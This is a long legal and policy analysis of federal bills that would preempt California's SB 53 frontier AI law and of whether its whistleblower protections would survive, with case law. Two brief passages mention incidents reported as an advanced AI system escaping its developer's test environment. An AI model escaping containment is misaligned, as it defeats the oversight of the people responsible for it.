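In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill by a single vote. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It exempted criminal penalties, laws that treat AI like comparable technology, and laws whose main purpose was to make AI easier to deploy. It included no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. SB 53 was still a bill, but because the ban covered enforcement throughout the ten years, it would have applied to SB 53 as soon as the law took effect.

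Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Every provision in such a bill must have a real effect on the federal budget, and a plain ban on state laws does not. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a funding condition. A later version required states to pause their AI laws if they wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money. Senator Maria Cantwell warned that the wording could also endanger money from the existing $42.45 billion program.

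A funding condition does not by itself preempt state law. California could have refused the money and kept enforcing its laws, though a state with expensive rural broadband projects might have found that harder.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on matters such as child safety and the use of a person's likeness, unless those laws placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day later and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

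State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the provision, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. But the vote to remove it makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because supporters had little reason to defend the provision once it was certain to fail. Cruz himself voted to remove it. The vote is better evidence of opposition to a broad moratorium with no federal rules than of opposition to preemption in general.

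### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 with the defense bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported that they were circulating language against enforcing state AI laws. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recalls that Trump declared the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". By then, SB 53 had been signed and was weeks from taking effect.

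The sponsors never published an agreed text, so we can't know exactly how the clause would have affected SB 53. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded in early December that it would not be in the defense bill, and Trump signed his executive order on December 11. An earlier draft of the order specifically criticized both SB 53 and Colorado's AI act, according to IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*, but the final version named only Colorado's.

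As of early December 2026, the next defense bill is still before Congress, and it is unconfirmed whether it contains a similar clause. Negotiators can add provisions shortly before the last votes, so anyone relying on SB 53 may want to check the final text.

### Blackburn's bill and the White House framework

Blackburn returned to the subject with her own bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes a duty of care requiring AI developers to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users, along with regular risk assessments. By most accounts, the bill's preemption clause covers state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk but not generally applicable law. This would weaken SB 53, whose company duties are almost entirely about catastrophic risk. There is no known vote on the bill.

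The White House published its own legislative framework on March 20, 2026, as the executive order had required. The framework makes recommendations to Congress and has no legal force. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the framework's central claim that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The White House also wanted to stop states from unduly burdening lawful uses of AI, or from penalizing developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. States could still enforce general laws that protect children.

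The White House's AI framework would give developers much and require little of them in return. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to shield developers from lawsuits and avoid creating a federal agency to write AI rules. The technology industry praised the framework, but, according to the article, a lack of consensus could doom it.

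SB 53 does not punish a developer for a customer's crimes, so the liability recommendation would barely affect it. The recommendation on AI development is a much greater threat. SB 53's framework covers how a company tests and secures models before release, and its quarterly summaries cover models that may never be released. The White House would presumably consider both to be regulation of AI development. Congress took up the recommendation on AI development three months later.

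### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft was the first prominent proposal to combine preemption with detailed federal duties for frontier developers.

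Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) provides that no state may "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. This wording covers existing laws as well as new ones, so California could not argue that SB 53 survives because it came first. The section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. If it expired, California could enforce SB 53 without passing it again.

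The draft has three exceptions. States could keep laws of general applicability and common-law remedies, laws on activities at or after a model's deployment, and any powers that the act itself gives them. The deployment exception is the most important for SB 53, because it would split the transparency chapter in unpredictable places:

- A framework's thresholds and tests for unreleased models look like regulation of development. The draft's definition of the word includes deciding before deployment whether a model meets its safety thresholds.
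- A transparency report is due when a model comes out, which suggests that the exception would save it. But large developers must also use the report to summarize assessments that they made earlier.
- An incident report would probably survive if the incident involved a released model. It would be much more vulnerable if someone stole the weights during training.
- The summaries of risk from internal use depend on what counts as deployment. Section 121 defines it as making a model available for use, without requiring that the user be outside the company, although another definition in the draft does require a third party. California could argue that a developer deploys a model when it gives it to its own staff.

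A developer would answer that these distinctions defeat section 121's stated purpose of creating uniform federal oversight of development. Courts would have needed years to settle the question, possibly more than the three the clause would last.

In exchange, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains, the draft would create federal requirements for transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the audits would happen twice a year. Licensed outside auditors would judge whether a large developer's safety practices were adequate, whereas compliance with SB 53 mostly depends on whether the company followed the practices it chose. A violation of the audit rules could cost $1 million for each day it continued.

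The draft also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does, including any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fell outside SB 53's reporting rule, according to the state, but a similar escape involving a model above the computing threshold could count under the federal definition.

The federal offer was substantial, but it did not win enough support. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought it was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The audit requirement would also have expired after three years, on the same day as the ban on state laws.

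### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the preemption clause in Section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk from frontier AI, outside auditing, and incident reporting. The clause preserves generally applicable laws, rules for those who deploy and use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules on their own purchase and use of AI.

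This change satisfied some critics of the June draft. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that Public Knowledge, a consumer technology group, now supported the bill because it left states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection. In another statement from Trahan's office, archived by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of the auditing research group AVERI welcomed the narrower preemption.

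The new clause is narrower than the June one but could be worse for SB 53. Transparency and incident reporting are the core of the law's transparency chapter, and the new clause has no general exception for developers' activities after deployment. The sponsors stopped targeting other state laws but still target those most like their own bill. Their summary gives SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples.

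California's best argument rests on the word "new". If it refers to obligations that a state creates after the federal law takes effect, SB 53 would survive, because its obligations date from January 2026. But "new" could also mean obligations beyond those in federal law, in which case SB 53 would be preempted wherever its requirements differ. The sponsors plainly intend the second reading, since they named a law already in force, which would make no sense under the first. However, a court would start with the enacted text and give little weight to a summary from a sponsor's office. If Congress wants to displace SB 53, it would be much safer to write "continue in effect", as it did in the June draft.

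The FRONTIER Act's requirements would increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. Any developer of a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both measured over three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly independent audit. SB 53's framework rule starts at $500 million in annual revenue, so the federal bill could cover a developer that spends heavily but has few customers. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would need ongoing outside assessments of whether their safeguards were adequate.

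The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewal possible based on new findings. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. SB 53 gives no California official any comparable power.

California would keep a role under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). A state attorney general could opt in to receive assessment reports and could sue the largest developers for federal penalties. The state would normally have to notify the U.S. Attorney General before suing. It could not sue if the federal government had already sued over the same violation, and a later federal suit would pause the state's case. California Attorney General Bonta would therefore gain access to audit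 findings that SB 53 does not give him but lose some control over enforcement.

The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

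### The shift toward a floor

In the autumn, the sponsors of the main proposals moved away from ceiling preemption. An exception was a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating to members of Congress. Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the draft would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warned that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. No member of Congress is known to have introduced it.

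Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19 and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Two weeks later, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared it in *The strongest AI bills yet* with two new proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. They found that none of the three would preempt stronger state laws, and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". That was a shift for Trahan, who had sponsored a ceiling aimed at SB 53 four months earlier. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

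The three bills differ widely in what they would require of developers. Trahan's would set no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, require models to meet federal safety standards, and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and until then SB 53 would remain the main source of requirements for the developers it covers.

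### Who decides that a state law is stronger

A federal floor protects SB 53 only if someone can tell which law is more protective, which is hard when the laws differ in several ways. According to its sponsors' summary, the July version of the FRONTIER Act makes a loss of control reportable even if no one is injured, and its penalties accumulate daily. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes injury or death, and it caps penalties at $1 million per violation. But SB 53 also requires developers to send reports to California and lets the state's Attorney General enforce the law without federal involvement.

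SB 53 might count as the weaker law if a judge compared the two laws as a whole, but parts of it could still count as stronger if the judge compared them provision by provision. Even then, a developer might argue that reporting to a second government adds paperwork without protecting anyone. California would answer that the second report does protect people, because a state agency can act when a federal one chooses not to.

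A bill's wording could avoid much of this dispute. The bill could leave state laws in place except where a company cannot obey both state and federal law, which would let weaker state laws survive too. It could instead displace every state law on the subject except stronger ones, and SB 53 would then survive only if it qualified as stronger. The statement that a bill does not preempt stronger state laws is consistent with either approach.

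Congress has let different people decide whether a state law can stand, depending on the field. Federal health privacy rules let a state law stand if it is "more stringent", and judges usually compare the individual provisions when a dispute reaches court. The main federal law on financial privacy, passed in 1999, lets a federal agency decide whether a state law protects consumers more.

When an agency decides whether to override state rules, its decision can change with the administration, as happened in trucking. A federal statute lets the Transportation Department set aside state truck safety rules that are stricter than its own if it finds that they have no safety benefit, are incompatible with federal rules or unreasonably burden interstate commerce. In 2008 the department refused to set aside California's meal and rest break rules for drivers because it did not consider them truck safety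 rules. In 2018, under a different administration, it reversed itself and set them aside, although California's rules had not changed in any relevant way. The Ninth Circuit upheld the new decision in 2021.

Courts have become less willing to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, but they would still give weight to the agency's factual findings about safety and burden. The July FRONTIER Act would put an Under Secretary chosen by the Commerce Secretary in charge of the federal system. If a later bill also let that officer decide which state laws are stronger, SB 53's survival could depend on the policy of whichever administration is in office. Letting courts decide would be slower but would better protect the law from a change of president.

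SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services decide whether a federal incident reporting standard can replace the state's. Congress could override that arrangement, but a federal minimum standard that preserved it would be the safest option for SB 53.

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of a national standard now mostly argue that federal oversight would be better, not that AI needs less oversight. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road", and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform rules to "a fifty-state patchwork". Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's escape of an advanced AI system from its developer's test environment as the kind of incident companies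 should have to disclose.

The federal proposal has several advantages over SB 53. The federal government has intelligence agencies and classified information that California lacks, and it can order a developer to stop anywhere in the country. Its proposed audits would check whether safety measures work, while under SB 53 the company largely makes that judgment itself. Staff at a single reporting office could also notice when two laboratories in different states had the same kind of failure.

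These advantages support a federal law, but most of them do not require displacing SB 53. The case for preemption also depends on the cost of complying with state laws. That cost appears modest so far, but it would grow much larger if states adopted conflicting testing rules, and supporters can reasonably argue that Congress should act first. A federal law could prevent such conflicts by barring only state rules that a developer cannot follow together with the federal ones.

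Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who cosponsored the bill, called it imperfect but wanted something that could pass this Congress and become law. Developers and many Republicans mainly want preemption from a federal bill, so supporters of stronger safety rules might have to accept some preemption. Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, is on the other side of the debate but similarly argued that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise.

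### The case for leaving states free to act

Opponents doubt that the federal government would keep its side of such a bargain. J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the June draft "disastrous". The group's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* argued that the draft would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

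Their strongest argument is that California's framework rule could lapse before the federal one was fully working if the July FRONTIER Act's preemption clause took effect immediately. The act would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and auditors, and agencies often miss such deadlines, as the missing Commerce Department list shows. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal rules are in force.

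A court could also strike down a federal law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the FRONTIER Act, warns against displacing named state laws when the federal replacement might not survive judicial review. The compelled-speech arguments against SB 53 apply to federal disclosure rules too, because the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states. If a court struck down the federal reporting duties but left the preemption clause standing, developers would not have to report to anyone. A clause reviving state law in that event would remove the risk.

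Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised a different objection, that the July bill preempts state safeguards without giving whistleblowers any way to report violations. How much of SB 53's whistleblower chapter such a clause would preempt is a separate legal question.

Opponents of preemption have the better case against the proposals Congress has considered. None of the sponsors has shown that complying with SB 53 costs enough to justify removing it before a tested federal system exists. The case would be much closer for a federal limit on state rules that took effect only once federal audits and reporting were running, particularly if state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. SB 53's company reports would then add less, but California would still lose the power to respond to new kinds of danger.

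### What a Democratic House changes

Democrats take control of the House when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Bills that the old Congress has not passed will expire, so the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and any rival bills will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will chair the House committees and decide which bills reach the floor. They can also block a budget reconciliation bill, the type of bill Republicans used for the 2025 moratorium.

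A ban on state AI laws with nothing in return is therefore very unlikely to pass in 2027 or 2028. Congress could still pass a ceiling, which would block stricter state rules, if it came with strong federal duties. Three Democrats sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, which made that bargain, and two years of negotiation could produce another. The sponsors of the November version could give up its floor, which lets states set stricter rules, to win Republican votes. The administration has also moved closer to the Democrats on oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and Schiff's approval requirement would in effect formalize its current approach to new models.

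The House could pass a floor bill in 2027, but the bill would usually need 60 votes in the Senate and then the signature of a president who has demanded a single federal standard since November 2025. If neither side gives way, Congress will pass nothing and SB 53 will stay in force. Republican leaders control the House until the new members take office, so their best remaining chance to pass a preemption clause on their own terms is to include it in one of the old Congress's last bills, such as the defense bill.

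## Whether a federal statute would displace the whistleblower protections too

The main preemption clauses before Congress concern AI models, their development, or what companies must disclose about them, and do not mention retaliation against employees. A developer that fired a safety researcher for calling the California Attorney General would probably still argue that such a clause bars the researcher's lawsuit, because SB 53's whistleblower chapter applies only to AI developers and is about AI risk. This argument should fail under most of the proposed wordings. However, the researcher could still lose protection for reporting violations of company duties that the federal statute had preempted.

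### How courts read a preemption clause

A court starts with the ordinary meaning of the preemption clause and any definitions and exceptions around it. If the meaning is unclear, the court considers Congress's purpose, and judges increasingly look for that purpose in the statute itself rather than in legislators' statements. If the clause does not cover the state law, the court turns to implied preemption. It asks whether a company could obey both laws, whether the state law obstructs the federal one, and whether Congress regulated the subject so thoroughly that it left no room for state law.

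States have traditionally regulated employment. In *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947), the Supreme Court said it would assume that Congress had not displaced state laws in such areas unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". Federal appeals courts disagree about how much of this presumption survived *Franklin* (2016), which refused to apply it to an express preemption clause. The Third Circuit still applies it in areas of traditional state regulation, as it did to an Illinois wage law in *Lupian v. Joseph Cory Holdings* (2018), while the Ninth Circuit does not apply it to express clauses. A researcher suing in California state court could still ask for the presumption, because those courts do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on federal law.

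*California Restaurant Association v. Berkeley* (2023) shows how broadly the Ninth Circuit can read an express preemption clause. Berkeley had banned gas pipes in new buildings, and a federal statute preempted local rules "concerning" the energy use of certain appliances. The city argued that it was regulating buildings, not appliances. The court ruled against the city because keeping gas out of a building also prevents the appliances inside from using it. A developer could similarly argue that a rule about firing safety staff is really a rule about AI safety.

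"Concerning" is a broader word than "regulating". In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court read a similar phrase, "relating to", broadly enough to cover state rules that merely had a connection with airfares. SB 53 itself uses broad wording to override local laws adopted since the start of 2025 that are "specifically related to" the regulation of frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. A city ordinance against firing AI whistleblowers might well fall under that phrase. The federal proposals mostly use narrower verbs, which helps whistleblowers.

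If a federal clause covers the whistleblower chapter, it will probably also bar employees' lawsuits under that chapter, even though the employees are private people and not the state. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of a frequent flyer program sued over changes to their benefits. The federal statute said that states could not "enact or enforce" certain laws, and the Court held that this barred the members' claims under Illinois's consumer fraud statute. Their contract claims survived because the airline had made those promises itself.

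### The nuclear worker and the mechanic

*English v. General Electric* (1990) is the best precedent for a California employee. Vera English, a laboratory technician at a nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained to her managers and to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission about safety violations, including radioactive spills that other workers had not cleaned up. When nothing changed, she left a contaminated table as she found it, marked the spots with red tape, and showed them to her supervisor a few days later. The company accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, and she eventually lost her job.

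A federal statute protected nuclear whistleblowers, but English missed its 30-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. General Electric argued that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety and that the federal remedy was exclusive.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that the federal government controls nuclear safety and that lawsuits like this one might influence how a company runs a plant, but it found the effect on safety decisions neither direct nor substantial enough to place the claim in the field reserved to the federal government. It also held that a detailed federal remedy does not ordinarily displace state remedies, and that the federal statute's short deadline did not justify denying her a state claim.

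The Court was equally protective of a state whistleblower statute in *Hawaiian Airlines v. Norris* (1994). Grant Norris, a mechanic, found a damaged part in a plane's landing gear and recommended replacing it. His supervisor had it sanded and put back, and the plane flew. Norris refused to sign the maintenance record, reported the problem to the Federal Aviation Administration, and soon lost his job. The airline argued that the Railway Labor Act, which also covers airlines, required him to arbitrate his claims under his union contract. The Court unanimously let him sue because Hawaii's whistleblower protection existed independently of that contract.

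Federal control of nuclear safety and aviation is far more extensive than anything now proposed for AI. If retaliation claims survived in those fields, a court should be slow to infer that a federal AI law displaces them.

### The flight attendant and the pilot's health

Airline employees have had more mixed results under the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service" of an airline. In *Botz v. Omni Air International* (2002), a flight attendant refused an assignment she believed would break federal rules on working hours. The airline fired her, and she sued under Minnesota's whistleblower statute, which protected refusals to work as well as reports. The Eighth Circuit held that federal law barred the claim because planes cannot take off without a minimum number of attendants, so a state right to refuse work could force airlines to cancel flights.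 The court also thought that a 2000 federal whistleblower law for airline workers confirmed that Congress wanted a single federal remedy.

The Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite result a year later in *Branche v. AirTran Airways*. An aircraft inspector had reported an alleged safety violation to the Federal Aviation Administration and sued under Florida law after AirTran fired him. The court found his claim unrelated to airline service because his report came after the event and did not interrupt any flight. The Third Circuit agreed in a pilot's case in 2005. In *Watson v. Air Methods* (2017), the full Eighth Circuit abandoned the broad reading in *Botz* and let a flight paramedic who had reported safety violations sue under Missouri law. The split has therefore mostly closed in favor of employees who report a danger, though it may remain for those who refuse to work.

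SB 53 is on the safer side of this distinction because it gives nobody a right to refuse to train or release a model. It protects disclosures to listed recipients, and a researcher's report to the Attorney General, for example, does not stop a training run.

The Ninth Circuit's closest decision is less favorable. In *Ventress v. Japan Airlines* (2010), a flight engineer sued under California's general whistleblower law, alleging that the airline had retaliated against him after he objected to its letting a sick pilot fly. The court held that his claim was preempted because federal law occupied the field of aviation safety and a jury would have to enter that field to decide whether the pilot was fit to fly. It did not decide the case under the Deregulation Act, and it added that federal aviation law does not bar every retaliation claim under California law.

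A developer would use *Ventress* if Congress created a federal licensing system for AI models. It could argue that a jury cannot decide whether a researcher had good reason to fear a catastrophe without second-guessing the agency that approved the model. The researcher could answer that the jury only has to decide whether the fear was reasonable, not whether the model was safe. This answer is fairly strong, but would be weaker if the agency had examined and dismissed the same danger before the researcher called the hotline.

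### The bank officer

Employees have done worst under the National Bank Act, a statute from the 1860s that lets a national bank's board dismiss its officers "at pleasure". In *Wiersum v. U.S. Bank* (2015), a vice president said the bank had fired him for objecting to illegal sales practices. The Eleventh Circuit, which had let the AirTran inspector sue under Florida's whistleblower statute, held that federal law barred the vice president's claim under the same statute. Earlier, the Fourth Circuit rejected a Maryland wrongful discharge claim in *Schweikert v. Bank of America* (2008), and the Ninth Circuit applied the same rule to a dismissed officer's contract and tort claims in *Mackey v. Pioneer National Bank* (1989).

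These courts reasoned that Congress had given banks a specific power to fire their officers, and that a state penalty for using that power contradicts it. They did not treat retaliation itself as a banking matter. The rule covers only officers, so a teller could still sue. It also has an exception relevant to AI law. In *Kroske v. U.S. Bank* (2005), the Ninth Circuit allowed an officer's age discrimination claim under Washington State law because a later federal statute had already prohibited such dismissals.

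None of the main AI proposals gives developers a right to dismiss staff, but Congress would have to be careful if it wrote a preemption clause as a right belonging to developers, the form that *Murphy v. NCAA* encourages. A right to be free of state AI rules would not resemble the bank statute, but a right to "manage" AI development free of state interference might come closer, because managing development includes deciding who works on a model.

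### Three wordings and one dismissal

Suppose someone steals the weights of an unreleased model from a large developer in San Francisco and uses the model in an attack that injures several people. The company had promised stronger security in its published framework, and it does not report the theft to OES. A researcher on the safety team tells the California Attorney General and loses their job. The Attorney General could seek penalties for the company's failure to report the theft and follow its framework, and the researcher could sue for retaliation.

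| Federal wording | Missing incident report | Broken framework | Retaliation claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No enforcement of laws regulating AI models (House moratorium, 2025) | Falls | Falls | Probably survives, but at some risk |
| No laws "specifically regulating the development" of models (draft of June 2026) | Probably falls, because the model was unreleased | Falls | Probably survives |
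| No new obligations on transparency, auditing or incident reporting (FRONTIER Act, July 2026) | Falls, unless "new" protects older laws | Falls, unless "new" protects older laws | Very likely survives |

The 2025 moratorium plainly covered a framework rule, which governs how a company tests and secures its models. Whether it covered incident reporting is slightly less certain, because that duty only requires a company to tell the state what has happened. But the moratorium's phrase "otherwise regulating" is broad, and few judges would exclude a reporting duty that a model's behavior triggers.

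The retaliation ban regulates how employers treat employees, not AI models. A developer's best counterargument is that the chapter singles out AI companies. The moratorium had an exemption for laws that treat AI like comparable technology, which would have protected a general whistleblower statute more easily than one written for frontier developers. But the exemption matters only if the main clause covers the law. The *Berkeley* decision shows that a court might look beyond what a rule directly regulates, so this wording carries more risk than the others.

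The employee has an easier argument under Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives draft because it defines "development" to cover a developer's acts "with respect to an artificial intelligence model" before deployment. Firing a person is not an act with respect to a model. A company might argue that choosing who evaluates a model is part of evaluating it, but then nearly every staffing decision at an AI laboratory would count as development.

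DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the clause could preempt the three state frontier laws, including SB 53, but does not separate their employment rules from their reporting rules. The sponsors' intentions do not help the employee either. In *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan's staff wrote that the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and that whistleblower standards belong at the federal level. They listed other laws, such as California's training-data rule, among those it would "preempt". But Roll Call noted that the bill does not distinguish between the two words. The section's heading uses "federalization", while the operative sentence bars state laws on development.

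The same office wrote that the draft would preserve generally applicable "labor and workplace protections". That phrase fits California's older whistleblower law better than SB 53, which covers only frontier developers. A judge who gave weight to the office's explanation could conclude that Congress meant to displace SB 53's whistleblower chapter and preserve the older law. The better view is that the definition of development controls, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding state anti-retaliation laws to the exceptions.

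One of the draft's exceptions may already preserve some of the whistleblower protections. Section 121 preserves any state law "authorizing, governing, or supporting" the exercise of powers that the act gives to a state attorney general. Those powers include suing large developers that break the federal audit rules. California could argue that protecting an employee who tells the Attorney General about such a violation supports that power, because he has to learn of a violation before he can sue over it. The argument would work well for a report about a failed audit but poorly for one about a danger unconnected to federal duties.

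The July FRONTIER Act is the most favorable of the three for retaliation claims, because a duty not to punish employees is not a duty to be transparent, undergo an audit or report an incident. A developer might cite Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, which described the national standard more loosely as covering "reporting of catastrophic risk", a phrase that could include an employee's call to the Attorney General. But the bill addresses incident reporting by developers, and an employee's voluntary warning imposes no duty on the company. BillTrack50's examples of preserved state authority don't include employment, but that shouldn't matter if the preemption clause doesn't cover employment.

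Some other duties in the whistleblower chapter are more vulnerable to preemption than the retaliation ban. A company could argue that the anonymous internal channel, with its updates and briefings, is a system for transparency about catastrophic risk. The argument is plausible for the quarterly briefings to directors, although "transparency" in the federal bill mostly refers to what companies publish. It is much weaker for the notice of employees' rights, which is ordinary employment law.

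The question may hardly arise under the three newest proposals because, as Hashim and colleagues found, they leave stronger state laws in place. If the final federal law did not protect whistleblowers, a state law that did would clearly be stronger on that point.

### What happens to the subjects an employee can report

A federal preemption clause that leaves the retaliation ban in place can still narrow its protection, because once federal law displaces the transparency chapter, employees have no violations of that chapter to report.

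In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), a coalition of whistleblower groups supported federal protections for AI whistleblowers but opposed giving up state AI laws in exchange. They argued that employees would have less reason to trust the system if the conduct they reported no longer broke any law. This is a strong objection to a moratorium on state laws that creates no federal duties. It is weaker against a bill that replaces California's duties on companies with similar federal ones and protects employees who report violations of them.

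SB 53 protects employees who report violations of California's transparency chapter, but it would not by itself protect those who report violations of a federal law that replaced the chapter. An employee who reported a missed federal audit would have to show that the failure also posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or use another law. The Legislature could fix this with a short amendment covering reports of violations of federal AI safety law. Under the June draft's wording, such an amendment would probably count as employment regulation and stay outside the ban.

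An employee who reports a violation of the displaced chapter might still be able to argue for protection. SB 53 requires only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation, and a researcher who called the hotline a week after Congress acted could reasonably have been unaware that the duty had lapsed. This argument would weaken as the change became well known. Employees who report a danger would not need it, because a model can be dangerous whether or not the company has broken a reporting rule.

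In the example of the stolen weights, the researcher should therefore tell the Attorney General about the danger as well as the missing report. If the researcher mentioned only the company's failure to file with OES, the claim could depend on a duty that Congress had removed.

### The federal protections on offer

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, is the main standalone proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and House members soon introduced a companion bill. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, from the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that in June 2025 more than 20 public interest organizations urged Congress to pass the act, citing retaliation and nondisclosure agreements. The Senate bill went to committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as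 of June 2026. It will expire with this Congress if neither chamber passes it.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act included its own whistleblower protections in section 113. DLA Piper says the draft incorporates provisions from several bipartisan bills, including provisions on whistleblowers. The July FRONTIER Act left the section out. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the omission odd because the bill would create a confidential reporting system open to the public. An employee could use the system to warn the federal government, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for doing so. It is unconfirmed whether the November revision restores the protections.

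| | SB 53 | Great American AI Act draft | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors, at almost any employer | Current and former employees and contractors | Nobody |
| Subjects | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of the transparency chapter | Violations of federal AI law; perhaps serious dangers | Security flaws, legal violations, dangerous practices | None |
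| Recipients | California Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, certain people in the company | Congress, the Justice Department, supervisors | A public reporting system, without protection |
| Does a state attorney general count? | Yes, California's | Not by name, but arguably yes | Not by name | No protection to extend |
| Main remedies | Court order during the case, attorney's fees, remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, attorney's fees | Reinstatement, double back pay | None |

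The federal proposals would protect many more people than SB 53, whose narrow definition of a covered employee is its biggest weakness by comparison. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* and the House draft both cover contractors and former workers. An engineer who discovered a problem outside their own job, or a contractor hired to test a model, would have a federal claim without proving that managing risk was part of the job.

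The draft is narrower in the subjects it covers. It defines an "AI violation" as a violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or operation of AI. A researcher who finds a dangerous capability may not be able to name a federal law the company has broken, particularly before Congress has enacted many laws on AI. SB 53 protects such a report if the danger is specific, substantial and potentially catastrophic. According to Fisher Phillips, the free-standing act would also cover dangerous practices.

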